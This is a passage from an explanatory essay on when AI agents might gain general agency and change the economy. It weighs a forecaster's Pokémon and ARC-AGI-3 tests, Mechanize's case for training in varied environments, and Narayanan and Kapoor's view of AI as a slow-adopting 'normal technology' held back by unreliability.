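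He also named evidence that would change his mind, such as models getting much better at Pokémon games or, more impressively, playing unfamiliar ones without a published guide. AI has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* and learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so by his own test he should now expect agency to arrive sooner. He had also guessed that AI would probably master something other than agency next, such as handling very long texts. The increasing length of the tasks AI can complete counts against that guess, at least in software. But all these successes were on tasks with a clear goal and a reliable score, and the judgement tasks that models still fail have neither.

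Erdil and Barnett founded Mechanize with Besiroglu in April 2025. In an essay that June, the three argued that AI agents adapt poorly because developers train them on too few kinds of task, and predicted that training them in thousands of varied environments would make them much more general. Mechanize sells such environments, so its founders have a financial interest in this explanation. With this argument, Erdil also comes closer to attributing the problem to a lack of practice, which developers can fix sooner than they can replicate half a billion years of evolution.

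### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think the order in which AI gains capabilities is little help in predicting when the economy will change. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that, like electricity, it is powerful but slow to take effect. Better models lead to products, then some people adopt those products, and finally organisations restructure around them. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric power. They took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around the assembly line.

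His examples make employment a weaker test of Erdil's forecast. Machine translation was close to human quality almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, but their number has since grown. When AI makes a task cheaper, people often want more of it, so a job can survive long after AI has learned its main task.

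Narayanan also thinks unreliability holds adoption back. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100, and a firm could then hand those tasks over to it. Or it might fail at each task 30 percent of the time, and someone would have to check all its work. His team found that over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

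But AI systems lack reliability, so this part of his case depends on a missing capability as well as on slow institutions. AI companies are probably the best place to distinguish the effects of the two, since they adopt their own tools as soon as the tools work. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress, yet people still direct the research there, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks of four to eight hours. Slow adoption can't explain those failures, or why robots drop dishes in a simulator, where there are no employers, customers or regulators to slow them down.
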